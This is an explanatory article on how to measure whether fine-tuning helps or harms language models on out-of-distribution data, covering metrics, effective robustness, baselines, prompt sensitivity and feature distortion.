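# Testing fine-tuned language models on data unlike their training data: knowledge graphs, question answering and text generation

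## What the test compares

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This gives it a broad command of language and a good deal of factual knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular job, such as summarising news or answering questions about a passage. Fine-tuning usually raises the model's score on that job.

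A fine-tuned model's test score normally comes from examples that researchers held back from the fine-tuning dataset, so they share its topics, style and quirks. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers typically test fine-tuned models only on such examples. Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source and process as the fine-tuning data. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the fine-tuning data in source, topic, style, format or task. It is an open question whether fine-tuning makes a model better or worse on OOD data.

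### Ways to train and ways to prompt

Most fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs an input x with a reference answer y, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability p(y | x). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers instead of learning to copy a reference answer. A reward function, such as a program that checks the final number in a sum, scores these answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable.

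Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds only a small share. LoRA, the best-known parameter-efficient method, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, training updates about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters are small new layers between the existing ones, and prefix-tuning learns a few vectors placed before the input. The choice of method can affect the OOD result. *SAFT* (2024) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and a sparse method that updates only a few important weights on five language tasks. Full fine-tuning usually came first or second on ID data, but the sparse method consistently beat it on OOD data, and beat LoRA on four of the five tasks.

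A model can also attempt a task without fine-tuning. In zero-shot prompting, the user supplies only an instruction or an input. In-context learning adds a few worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. These are the usual ways to score the base model, which here means the model before the fine-tuning under test, even if its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

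### Four scores

In the basic design, researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on an ID set and an OOD set, using the same scoring rule each time. The figures in this table are invented to show how the scores relate to each other.

| | ID test set | OOD test set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned model | 85 | 62 |

The fine-tuned model looks fragile in the bottom row, where it scores 23 points lower on the OOD set than on its own dataset. But the right-hand column shows that fine-tuning raised the OOD score by 7 points. The model learned a lot about its own dataset, and a little of that carried over to the OOD set. If the base model had scored 70 on the OOD set, the bottom row would be the same, but fine-tuning would have lowered the OOD score by 8 points.

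So the base model's OOD score is the most important one to include, because without it nobody can tell whether fine-tuning damaged the model or the test set is just hard. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023) tested models on deciding whether a text is for or against something, using one dataset for testing after fine-tuning on all the others. Mistral 7B, an open model, got similar scores on two of the datasets, 0.45 on SemEval2016 and 0.41 on covid-lies. But compared with zero-shot prompting, the fine-tuned models in the study tended to do much worse on SemEval2016 and better on covid-lies.

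The base model's ID score shows how much room there was for improvement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on five tasks with 2,000 to 6,000 examples each. On Amazon product reviews, the fine-tuned versions scored slightly below the base model with in-context examples, probably because Llama-2 was already good at judging sentiment. When fine-tuning produces hardly any ID gain, an unchanged OOD score is weak evidence about whether gains carry over to OOD data.

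The test is meant to measure the fine-tuned model's score on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Readers also need its in-distribution (ID) score to tell whether a model that does badly on OOD data has learned only its own dataset or failed to learn even that.

Studies do not routinely report all four scores. Hupkes and colleagues remark that few studies that fine-tune on one set of tasks and test on another compare results with and without fine-tuning, though doing so would be easy. Part of the reason is that older models such as BERT get a new output layer for each task during fine-tuning, and the model has no usable score on the task until that layer is trained. Studies of such models mostly report the bottom row.

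With newer models, the base model's score depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues left out zero-shot results for the base model, Llama-2, on several of their text-generation sets because it generally failed to do the task even when the prompt spelled out what was wanted. On those sets, they compared the fine-tuned models, which need no worked examples, with Llama-2 given one, two or four. This is reasonable, but it means the models differ in their prompts as well as their weights. The measured gain from fine-tuning would be larger if the base model were given only a bare instruction.

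### How far away the test data are

Test data can differ from the fine-tuning data in many ways. Yang and colleagues divide these differences into three settings, and most studies fit this division.

The test closest to the training data uses held-out data from the same source or a nearly identical one. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, is tested on SQuAD questions it has not seen. A news summariser trained on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, is tested on other BBC articles. The ID column of the table covers this test.

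Next comes the same task on a different dataset. The SQuAD model gets questions about biomedical abstracts: it still has to find the answer in a passage, but the vocabulary is new and so are the kinds of thing people ask. The XSum summariser gets PeerRead, a collection built around scientific peer reviews. (The sample that Yang and colleagues print from it has what looks like a paper's abstract as the input and its title as the reference summary, so the expected output changes along with the subject.)

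The third setting is a different task altogether, such as asking the news summariser to label reviews as positive or negative.

Knowledge graphs need a little more introduction. A knowledge graph is a store of facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)
- (Marie Curie, field of work, chemistry)

The schema is the set of classes and relations that the graph uses. Here the classes are person, city, country and discipline, and the schema might specify that "born in" links a person to a city. A common task is to fill a gap, as in (Marie Curie, born in, ?), which is different from answering questions in prose. A language model can attempt it once someone has written the triple out as text. The closest test uses held-out triples from the same graph. A graph about medicines is a much harder test. It might contain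 (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes), whose subject, object and relation were all absent from the fine-tuning data. Even a graph about the same people can have an unfamiliar schema, for instance one that stores Curie's birthplace in reverse, as (Warsaw, birthplace of, Marie Curie).

The middle setting, testing on another dataset, covers such a wide range of difficulty that a result means very little unless the reader knows which dataset was used. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, fine-tuned T5-large, a text-to-text model, to sort Amazon reviews into positive, negative and neutral. It got 90.9% right on held-out Amazon reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but only 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of deliberately difficult sentences with the same three labels.

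Some notation from Hupkes and colleagues helps to separate two things that can change. Write the distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A covariate shift changes the inputs, p(x), but not the rule that maps each input to its correct output. Moving from Wikipedia to biomedical passages is mostly a covariate shift. A label shift, as Yang and colleagues use the term, changes p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. A full shift changes both. XSum and CNN/DailyMail are both news datasets, but CNN/DailyMail summaries run to several sentences, and Yang and colleagues count it as out-of-domain largely for that reason. A model that writes one excellent sentence about a CNN article will score lower there, but it probably hasn't become a worse summariser, since it is following the convention it learned. The stance study says its own mixed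 results may similarly arise because its datasets define stance differently.

When a model is tested on a different task, it may not recognize that the task has changed. *Amuro and Char* (2024) found that Llama3-8B, after fine-tuning on classification, fell by an average of 61.0% on generation tasks relative to models with no fine-tuning. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, classification-tuned models scored almost zero on generation and mostly output labels from their training data. The prompts for all the tasks had opened with the same symbols. When the experimenters reworded the prompts, the model tuned on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries of XSum articles, though it still failed at writing questions. At least part of the near-zero score therefore came from a misleading cue rather than a lost ability.

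### Natural shift, artificial changes and detection

Researchers also use "OOD" for tests with different aims. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups work on adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and dataset biases under the term. The most important shifts for judging fine-tuning are natural ones, where the test data differ because people wrote or collected them in different circumstances.

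Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, created natural shifts either by splitting one dataset by its metadata or by pairing two similar datasets from separate origins. One dataset they split is for judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, trained on sentence pairs from telephone transcripts, scored 81.4% on more telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation, so a natural shift can leave scores almost unchanged.

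Artificial perturbation alters existing test items. *DecodingTrust* (2023) took 872 sentences from film reviews and used a paraphrasing program to rewrite them in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. GPT-4's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 94.4% on the originals to 83.1% on the more heavily altered biblical versions, and GPT-3.5's fell from 88.7% to 63.1%. The method is attractive because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but the size of the change is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% or 64.6% on the Shakespearean versions, depending on one setting of the paraphrasing program. A heavier rewrite may well also blur the sentiment that the model has to detect.

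Robustness to such edits may not predict robustness to natural shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Text could behave differently, which is a reason to measure natural shift in text directly.

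In practice, the border between natural shift and deliberate attack is blurred. For question answering, BOSS, the suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled, pairs SQuAD with news questions, quiz questions and AdversarialQA. People wrote the AdversarialQA questions about SQuAD's own passages, with a model in the loop, to make them hard for models. An average over the three datasets therefore mixes a change of source with a deliberate attack. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless gives BOSS as an example of OOD benchmarks, which it describes as tests of natural shift.

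Detection is a separate problem, in which the model, or a monitor attached to it, has to detect that an input is unfamiliar so that it can abstain or hand over to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues measure this by the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) includes a version in which the unfamiliar texts belong to categories that the classifier has no label for, so it cannot classify them correctly.

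The same goes for questions about events later than a model's training data, which DecodingTrust and, more recently, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also call OOD. In DecodingTrust, GPT-4 correctly answered 77.4% of news questions from 2020 and 20.2% of those from early 2023. The drop doesn't measure lost skill, because GPT-4 declined to answer 72.6% of the later questions, and the experimenters count declining as the right response.

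### Unlike which data

A dataset is OOD only relative to other data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on one set of film reviews, SST-2, and tested them on another, IMDb, then swapped the two, so each set was ID in one experiment and OOD in the other. For a language model, the reference point could be the pre-training data or the fine-tuning data.

Pre-training data make a poor reference point because outsiders rarely know what they contain. DecodingTrust altered its test sentences because, without access to the GPT models' training data, no existing dataset could be assumed to be unfamiliar to them. Experimenters do control the fine-tuning data, so most of this work defines in-distribution (ID) data as the dataset for which the experimenter optimised the model. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) states this convention explicitly.

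The convention is workable, but it changes what an OOD score means. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask how to define a shift when a model's pre-training data may already include text like the test data, or even the test items themselves (contamination), and they call the matter unresolved. A model pre-trained on much of the web has very probably been trained on biomedical abstracts. If it answers biomedical questions well after fine-tuning on SQuAD, it may have learned a skill from SQuAD's Wikipedia passages that carries over to medicine, or it may have kept an ability it already had. The base model's score on the same questions is the best available evidence of which happened.

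## How a gain or loss is scored

To compare the base model with the fine-tuned one, researchers need a rule for grading each answer and a way to combine the four resulting scores. Either choice can determine whether fine-tuning appears to have helped on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

### Marking one answer

In classification, accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Short written answers are harder to mark because people word the same answer differently. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Wikipedia question set, used two measures that later question-answering studies adopted. Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it isn't. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and articles such as "the".

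Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. For F1, dropping "the" leaves four words in the reference and two in the answer. Both of the model's words appear in the reference, so precision, the share of the model's words that are right, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 combines them:

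F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The score for a test set is the average over its questions, usually multiplied by 100.

On OOD data, a question-answering model can lose marks over conventions, much as the one-sentence summariser does on CNN/DailyMail. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked the people who supplied extra reference answers to pick the shortest stretch of text that answered the question, so a model fine-tuned on SQuAD should learn to be brief, whatever other datasets expect. F1 softens the penalty but doesn't remove it. (Summaries and knowledge graphs need other scores, such as ROUGE and Hits@1, but the comparisons below work in much the same way for those.)

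Some studies also track cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the reference text a high probability. A model's loss can get worse while its accuracy improves, or the reverse. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning on a card puzzle, in which the model writes down each card's value and then a formula. In the OOD version, the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13. Between the 50th and 140th saved copies of the model, OOD loss and OOD accuracy both rose. The models were getting worse at the unfamiliar card values but better at finding formulas, and the first change affected the loss more. Accuracy is the more useful measure here for anyone who needs right answers, though the rising loss did reflect a real error.

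### Gaps and changes

The next table uses invented scores for a base model and its fine-tuned version. The last two rows depend on an invented trend, explained below.

| | How to calculate it | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID) score | | 40 | 80 |
| OOD score | | 38 | 50 |
| ID-OOD gap | ID − OOD | 2 | 30 |
| Relative drop | (ID − OOD) / ID | 5% | 37.5% |
| OOD score that the trend predicts | from the ID score | 27.2 | 56.7 |
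| Effective robustness | OOD − predicted OOD | +10.8 | −6.7 |

The before-after change is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same test set. Here it is +40 on the ID set and +12 on the OOD set.

The gap grew by 28 points, the ID gain minus the OOD gain (40 − 12). It widens whenever fine-tuning helps more on its own dataset than elsewhere, so a wider gap is not in itself a sign of harm.

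Relative drop makes it easier to compare tasks on which models score at very different levels, but it doesn't account for guessing. If both test sets consisted of yes-or-no questions, a fall from 80 to 50 would mean the model did no better than guessing on the OOD set, yet the relative drop would be only 37.5%.

Both measures also mix up two things: how badly a model copes with new data, and how hard the new data are. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give a hypothetical case. A model trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, a gap of 15 points. But a model trained on B itself would score only 80 on B. So 10 of the 15 points come from B being harder, and only 5 from having trained on the wrong data. They call the first comparison the source drop and the second the target drop:

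source drop = (trained on A, tested on A) − (trained on A, tested on B)

target drop = (trained on B, tested on B) − (trained on A, tested on B)

They then ran more than 14,000 such shifts with 21 models on seven tasks. For fine-tuned question-answering models, the difference in difficulty between the two datasets accounted for 75% of the variation in source drop and 14% of the variation in target drop. The source drop partly reflects difficulty by definition, since it equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty. Even so, a large gap on a deliberately hard test set is poor evidence of fragility. Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled data to train a model on the new dataset, and often there isn't enough. The before-after change needs less labelled data and also avoids mistaking difficulty for fragility, because both models answer the same questions.

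Researchers who test on several OOD sets usually report the average score. Yuan and colleagues reported 89.3% on Yelp reviews and 47.4% on DynaSent, which average 68%, far from both scores. Averages of before-after changes can mislead in the same way, since a gain on one dataset can cancel out a loss on another. It is therefore useful to report the worst score too. Calderon and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned as a sentiment classifier, lost 3.0 points on average when the domain changed, but 13.9 in the worst case. The larger loss matters to users who can't predict what data will arrive. However, the worst score is noisier than the average because it rests on a single test set, and it tends to get worse as experimenters add more sets.

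### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on ID data usually score higher on OOD data too, so some of the 12-point OOD gain in the example would be expected from any model whose ID score had doubled. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, is meant to subtract that expected gain.

The experimenter first scores a collection of comparison models on both test sets and fits a line that predicts OOD score from ID score. The effective robustness of a new model is its actual OOD score minus the score that the line predicts for it. Written out in full, as in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), it is

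effective robustness = OOD − logit⁻¹(β₁ · logit(ID) + β₀)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, and β₁ and β₀ are the slope and intercept of the line. The invented trend in the table has β₁ = 0.7 and β₀ = −0.7. The base model's ID score of 0.40 has a logit of −0.405. The line turns this into 0.7 × (−0.405) − 0.7 = −0.984, which converts back to an OOD score of 27.2. The base model actually scored 38, so its effective robustness is about +11. For the fine-tuned model, logit(0.80) is 1.386, the line gives 0.270, and the predicted score is 56.7. It scored 50, so its effective robustness is about −7.

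Fine-tuning raised the actual OOD score by 12 points and the predicted one by 29.5. Performance on new data therefore improved, but robustness, meaning the actual score relative to the predicted one, fell. Reporting only one of these results would probably mislead readers.

The same thing happens with real models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured pre-trained image classifiers after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose, then fell even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. Effective robustness can also be positive when training has lowered OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues took classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images and tested them on small changes between video frames. On one of the video sets, these models had 6.7 points of effective robustness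 on average, but the training had lowered the ResNet50 versions' accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points. Such models do better on OOD data than their ID accuracy would suggest, but worse than they would have done without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore want a method to raise OOD accuracy (they call the before-after change "relative robustness") as well as produce positive effective robustness.

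#### Why the axes are stretched

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A gain from 50% to 55% is 0.20 logit units, while a gain from 90% to 95% is 0.75, which is sensible because the second gain halves the model's errors. The logit also keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line through raw percentages can go outside that range. But Taori and colleagues chose it mainly because it gave the best straight-line fit.

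Changing the axes sometimes improves the straight-line fit only slightly. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared scales on the image test sets ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2. A straight line explained 98% of the variation between models on ordinary axes and practically all of it on logit axes or on probit axes, which stretch the scale in a similar way based on the normal curve. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), two joined straight lines on ordinary axes fit almost as well as one line on probit axes. The logit scale is therefore used for convenience and does not reflect a law about how models behave.

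*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the trend stayed curved even on probit axes when the datasets contained spurious correlations. Models can use these correlations as shortcuts, predicting the right answer from surface features without the skill that the dataset is meant to test. If the true trend is curved and the experimenter fits a straight line, some models will appear to have gained or lost robustness merely because of where they sit on the curve.

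#### Robust compared with what

The choice of comparison models matters at least as much as the choice of axes. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models. It plotted F1 on SQuAD against average F1 on 15 other question-answering datasets for more than 350 models. It fitted the trend to the fully fine-tuned models, so their effective robustness as a group is about zero by construction. A base model has not been trained on SQuAD, so its SQuAD score is low for its general ability. The line then predicts a low OOD score, which raises the model's effective robustness. Some of the robustness that a base model appears to lose in fine-tuning therefore comes from its low ID score before fine-tuning.

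That doesn't make the fine-tuned model's −7 in the example meaningless. It means that comparison models with an ID score of 80 typically get about 57 on the OOD set, so there are probably better ways of reaching 80. A researcher comparing fine-tuning methods needs this figure, because otherwise a method that merely trains models to a higher ID score will look like one that makes them generalise better. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) raises a similar complaint about an earlier comparison of rankings across OOD sets, which did not control for ID performance. (Partial correlation is another way to make that correction.)

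A user choosing between models needs their OOD scores, measured on data as close as possible to the user's own. In the experiments by Awadalla and colleagues, the best model on SQuAD was fully fine-tuned. It scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model using in-context learning, and about the same on the OOD sets. The in-context model has better effective robustness, but that alone gives a user no reason to prefer it. A user deciding whether to fine-tune a model they already have needs the before-after change. The gap is mostly useful to someone who has seen only a published ID score and wants to know how far to discount it.

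### What prompt the base model gets

Every before-after change depends on the "before" score, which is easy to make too low. One SQuAD question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the reference answer is "gravity". Suppose the base model, prompted zero-shot, answers "Precipitation falls because of gravity". This is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and only 0.33 on F1, because just one of its five words appears in the reference. After fine-tuning, the model answers "gravity" and scores 1 on both measures, although it has learned only how long an answer should be.

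In-context learning, also called few-shot prompting, avoids much of this problem by showing the base model example answers. Suppose the base model's OOD score of 38 in the table came from a few-shot prompt, and a bare instruction (a zero-shot prompt) would have scored 20. Fine-tuning gains 30 points over the zero-shot score, but the few-shot prompt would have gained 18 of those without any training. The few-shot score is usually the fairer baseline for measuring what fine-tuning taught the model. The zero-shot score still matters to users who plan to send bare instructions, and reporting both takes little extra work.

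Awadalla and colleagues took their worked examples from SQuAD, the same dataset they used for fine-tuning, so neither kind of model saw anything from the OOD sets. Examples from those sets would have given the base model help that the fine-tuned one never had. Calderon and colleagues gave Mistral 7B four examples of a task that involves picking out opinions about particular features of a product. The model averaged 49.9 when the examples came from the same domain as the test and 43.5 when they came from another.

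Fine-tuned models can be at a disadvantage if the test prompt doesn't look like their training data. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured out-of-distribution performance as average accuracy on six tests of science and common-sense knowledge, with five worked examples in each prompt. The paper used a chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, only for the fine-tuned models. They had been trained with the template and the base models hadn't, so each got a familiar format. This seems fair to me, but the measured change then includes any effect of the template. Testing the fine-tuned models without the template as well would show how large that effect is.

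### Prompts, seeds and sampling error

Even a well-chosen prompt is only one of many possible wordings. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi scored each model before and after fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of the same instruction, none used in training. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when the model ranked relevant passages nearer the top. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. After one version of the fine-tuning, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The measured gain was therefore 0.28 with one paraphrase and 0.07 with another.

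The models in that study had already had general instruction training before they were fine-tuned, and the test was close to the fine-tuning data, so scores may well vary more across prompts for raw base models on OOD data. Larger models varied less. The 8-billion-parameter model scored between 0.69 and 0.73 before fine-tuning, and Choi could not establish that fine-tuning increased or decreased its spread across prompts. Averaging over several paraphrases is the obvious remedy. Reporting the best of many prompts tried on the test set does not solve the problem, especially if only one of the two models gets that treatment.

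The score can also depend on how the program extracts the answer. In free generation, the model writes its answer. In forced choice, the program picks the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model can't fail by using the wrong format. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy more sensitive to the wording of the prompt under free generation, but this pattern did not appear under forced choice. Badly formatted answers can't explain the discrepancy, since more than 99% of the generated answers were valid. The differences were tiny (the spread rose from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017 under free generation), so the result is mainly a reason to use the same scoring method before and after fine-tuning.

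#### Repeated runs

Two fine-tuning runs on identical data can end with different scores, because the random seed determines the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. Under one paraphrase, Choi's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.702 before fine-tuning, while three fine-tuned copies averaged 0.690, with a standard deviation of 0.020. A researcher who had trained only one copy could easily have reported a gain, even though the average score fell slightly.

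Three seeds are few, but much better than one. The base model doesn't need repeating across seeds because there is only one copy of it.

#### Confidence intervals

The test questions are also a sample. The smallest and largest OOD sets that Awadalla and colleagues used have 674 and 16,980 questions. For a model that gets half of the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way on the smallest set and less than 1 point on the largest. On the smallest set, the invented 12-point gain would have a margin of roughly 5 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

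The two models' scores aren't independent, because both models answer the same questions. A paired bootstrap makes use of this. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with repeats allowed, scores both models on it and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions (Choi used 10,000), the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. If the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, the interval is narrower than it would be with independent samples. The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. Choi treated the three trained copies as fixed, and checked separately that the main result held when any one of them was left out.

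Effective robustness needs wider margins of error because the trend line is an estimate. Taori and colleagues refitted their line 1,000 times on resampled sets of models to see how much it varied. The line is most reliable in the range of ID scores where there are many comparison models. A base model with an unusually low ID score may fall well outside that range, in which case its effective robustness depends on extrapolating the line.

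#### Which checkpoint to test

Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and the measured gain or loss depends on which one is scored as the fine-tuned model. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), ID accuracy rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, while OOD accuracy peaked early and then declined, so the experimenters could have reported a gain or a much weaker result from the same run. They tested checkpoints at regular intervals and picked the one with the highest OOD performance to represent the early stage. This is a reasonable way to show that a peak exists, but it overestimates what fine-tuning normally achieves, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck and a user without labelled OOD data couldn't have found that checkpoint.

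Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in research on image models. Work on DomainBed, a widely used set of tests, showed that tuning a method's settings on the test data inflates its results, and recommended choosing them on held-back data from the training distribution. Calderon and colleagues tuned their models this way. Yu and colleagues note that neither BOSS nor GLUE-X, the two main OOD test suites for language that they review, addresses the problem.

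When ID accuracy keeps rising, choosing the checkpoint by ID score means using a late one, possibly long after OOD accuracy has peaked. The resulting OOD score is still the right figure for a user who has only ID data to choose with. A researcher who wants to know how good the model could have been can choose the checkpoint on one OOD dataset and report the score on another.

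## The view that fine-tuning narrows a model

Many researchers think that fine-tuning improves a model on one dataset at the expense of the general ability it gained in pre-training. This could mean that the fine-tuned model scores lower than the base model on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or only that its OOD score rises less than it would have with a better training method. Either would matter to someone choosing a training method, but only a drop below the base model's score is a reason not to fine-tune.

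### Distorted features

An image classifier has two parts. A large pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small output layer, called the head, turns those features into a label. The new task has its own labels, so pre-training usually doesn't produce a head for it. Fine-tuning therefore starts with good features and a head with random weights.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this combination does damage. They compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains the head and leaves the features alone. Their proof uses a simplified model,

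f(x) = v · Bx

where x is the input, B is the matrix that produces the features, and v is the head. The argument goes like this:

1. The random head makes large errors at first, and training reduces them by changing v and B together.
2. Every update to B is built out of the training inputs. B therefore changes only in directions that the training data cover. In any direction at right angles to all the training inputs, it stays exactly as it was.
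3. Training ends with a head that fits the changed features.
4. An OOD input may point partly in a direction that the training data didn't cover. Its features there are the old ones, and the new head doesn't fit them.

In a small invented example of the effect, each input has two coordinates, and the correct output is their sum. Pre-training has found the perfect feature, B = (1, 1), so the right head is v = 1. In the fine-tuning data, the second coordinate is always 0. Linear probing learns v = 1 and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning from a random head of v = 2 lowers both v and the first entry of B, and with small training steps it ends at about v = 1.82 and B = (0.55, 1). The model still gets the training data right, because 1.82 × 0.55 = 1, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.82 instead of 1.

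Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the OOD error stays above a certain level throughout training, however small the steps. That level depends on how far the starting head is from the right one, which suggests training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head would start at 1, and B would have no error to correct.

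They tested this on real image classifiers, with six in-distribution (ID) test sets and ten OOD ones. The figures are average accuracies.

| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, both of which closely imitate the training dataset. Even when the experimenters used OOD labels to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

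The direct evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001, which is better evidence that the randomly initialized head causes much of the movement.

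These results, all from vision, show that linear probing was a better way to use the same features than fine-tuning when the shift was large. They don't show that fine-tuning lowered a model's OOD score, because a base model without a head has no such score.

Feature distortion from a random head is mainly a concern for BERT-style classifiers, which get a new output layer, and for anyone who attaches one to a newer model. A language model that classifies a review by writing the word "positive" uses the output layer it already had from pre-training. Kumar and colleagues note that fine-tuning from a perfect head may do no harm, but the existing layer isn't necessarily a good starting point. A base model that rarely answers in the required form still has large errors to correct at the start of training.

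### Robustness lost during training

As the last section described, Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rises and then falls as pre-trained image classifiers are fine-tuned. Classifiers trained from scratch never had much of it, and the peak was higher after pre-training on larger and more varied data. This suggests that the robustness comes from pre-training and that fine-tuning gradually removes it. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a pre-trained model had none left on ImageNetV2, a close imitation of ImageNet, but kept some on two less similar test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

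The robust models also classified different images correctly. Andreassen and colleagues collected the 4.8% of test images that every ordinary comparison model got wrong. A pre-trained model at its peak of robustness classified 237 of them correctly, about one in ten. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers was much more like the comparison models'. This is good evidence that fine-tuning narrows a model in some sense, because the model lost something distinctive it had gained from pre-training.

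But out-of-distribution accuracy was still rising, so a user would have been better off with the later model. The loss of robustness matters more to researchers who hope to combine the early model's robustness with the later model's accuracy. None of the methods that Andreassen and colleagues tried achieved this.

One of those methods tested whether robustness disappears because the model forgets its pre-training data. After a classifier was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any effective robustness. Forgetting and lost robustness are therefore at least partly separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Reusing the pre-trained head, by matching the new labels to old ones, didn't preserve robustness either.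 A language model's existing output layer may therefore protect it from feature distortion but not from losing robustness.

### One task's format imposed on others

Fine-tuning can narrow a text-generating model even without adding a new layer. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, on a dataset called RTE. It consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to write "True" if one sentence follows from the other and "False" if it doesn't. They then gave the model other tasks, with a worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations into German were also "True" or "False".

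The scores fell accordingly. Exact match on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, went from 17.6 to 0.15, and six of the eight test tasks ended at or near zero. These are negative before-after changes, and large ones. (The average over all eight tasks fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, because a big gain on one task hid most of the losses.)

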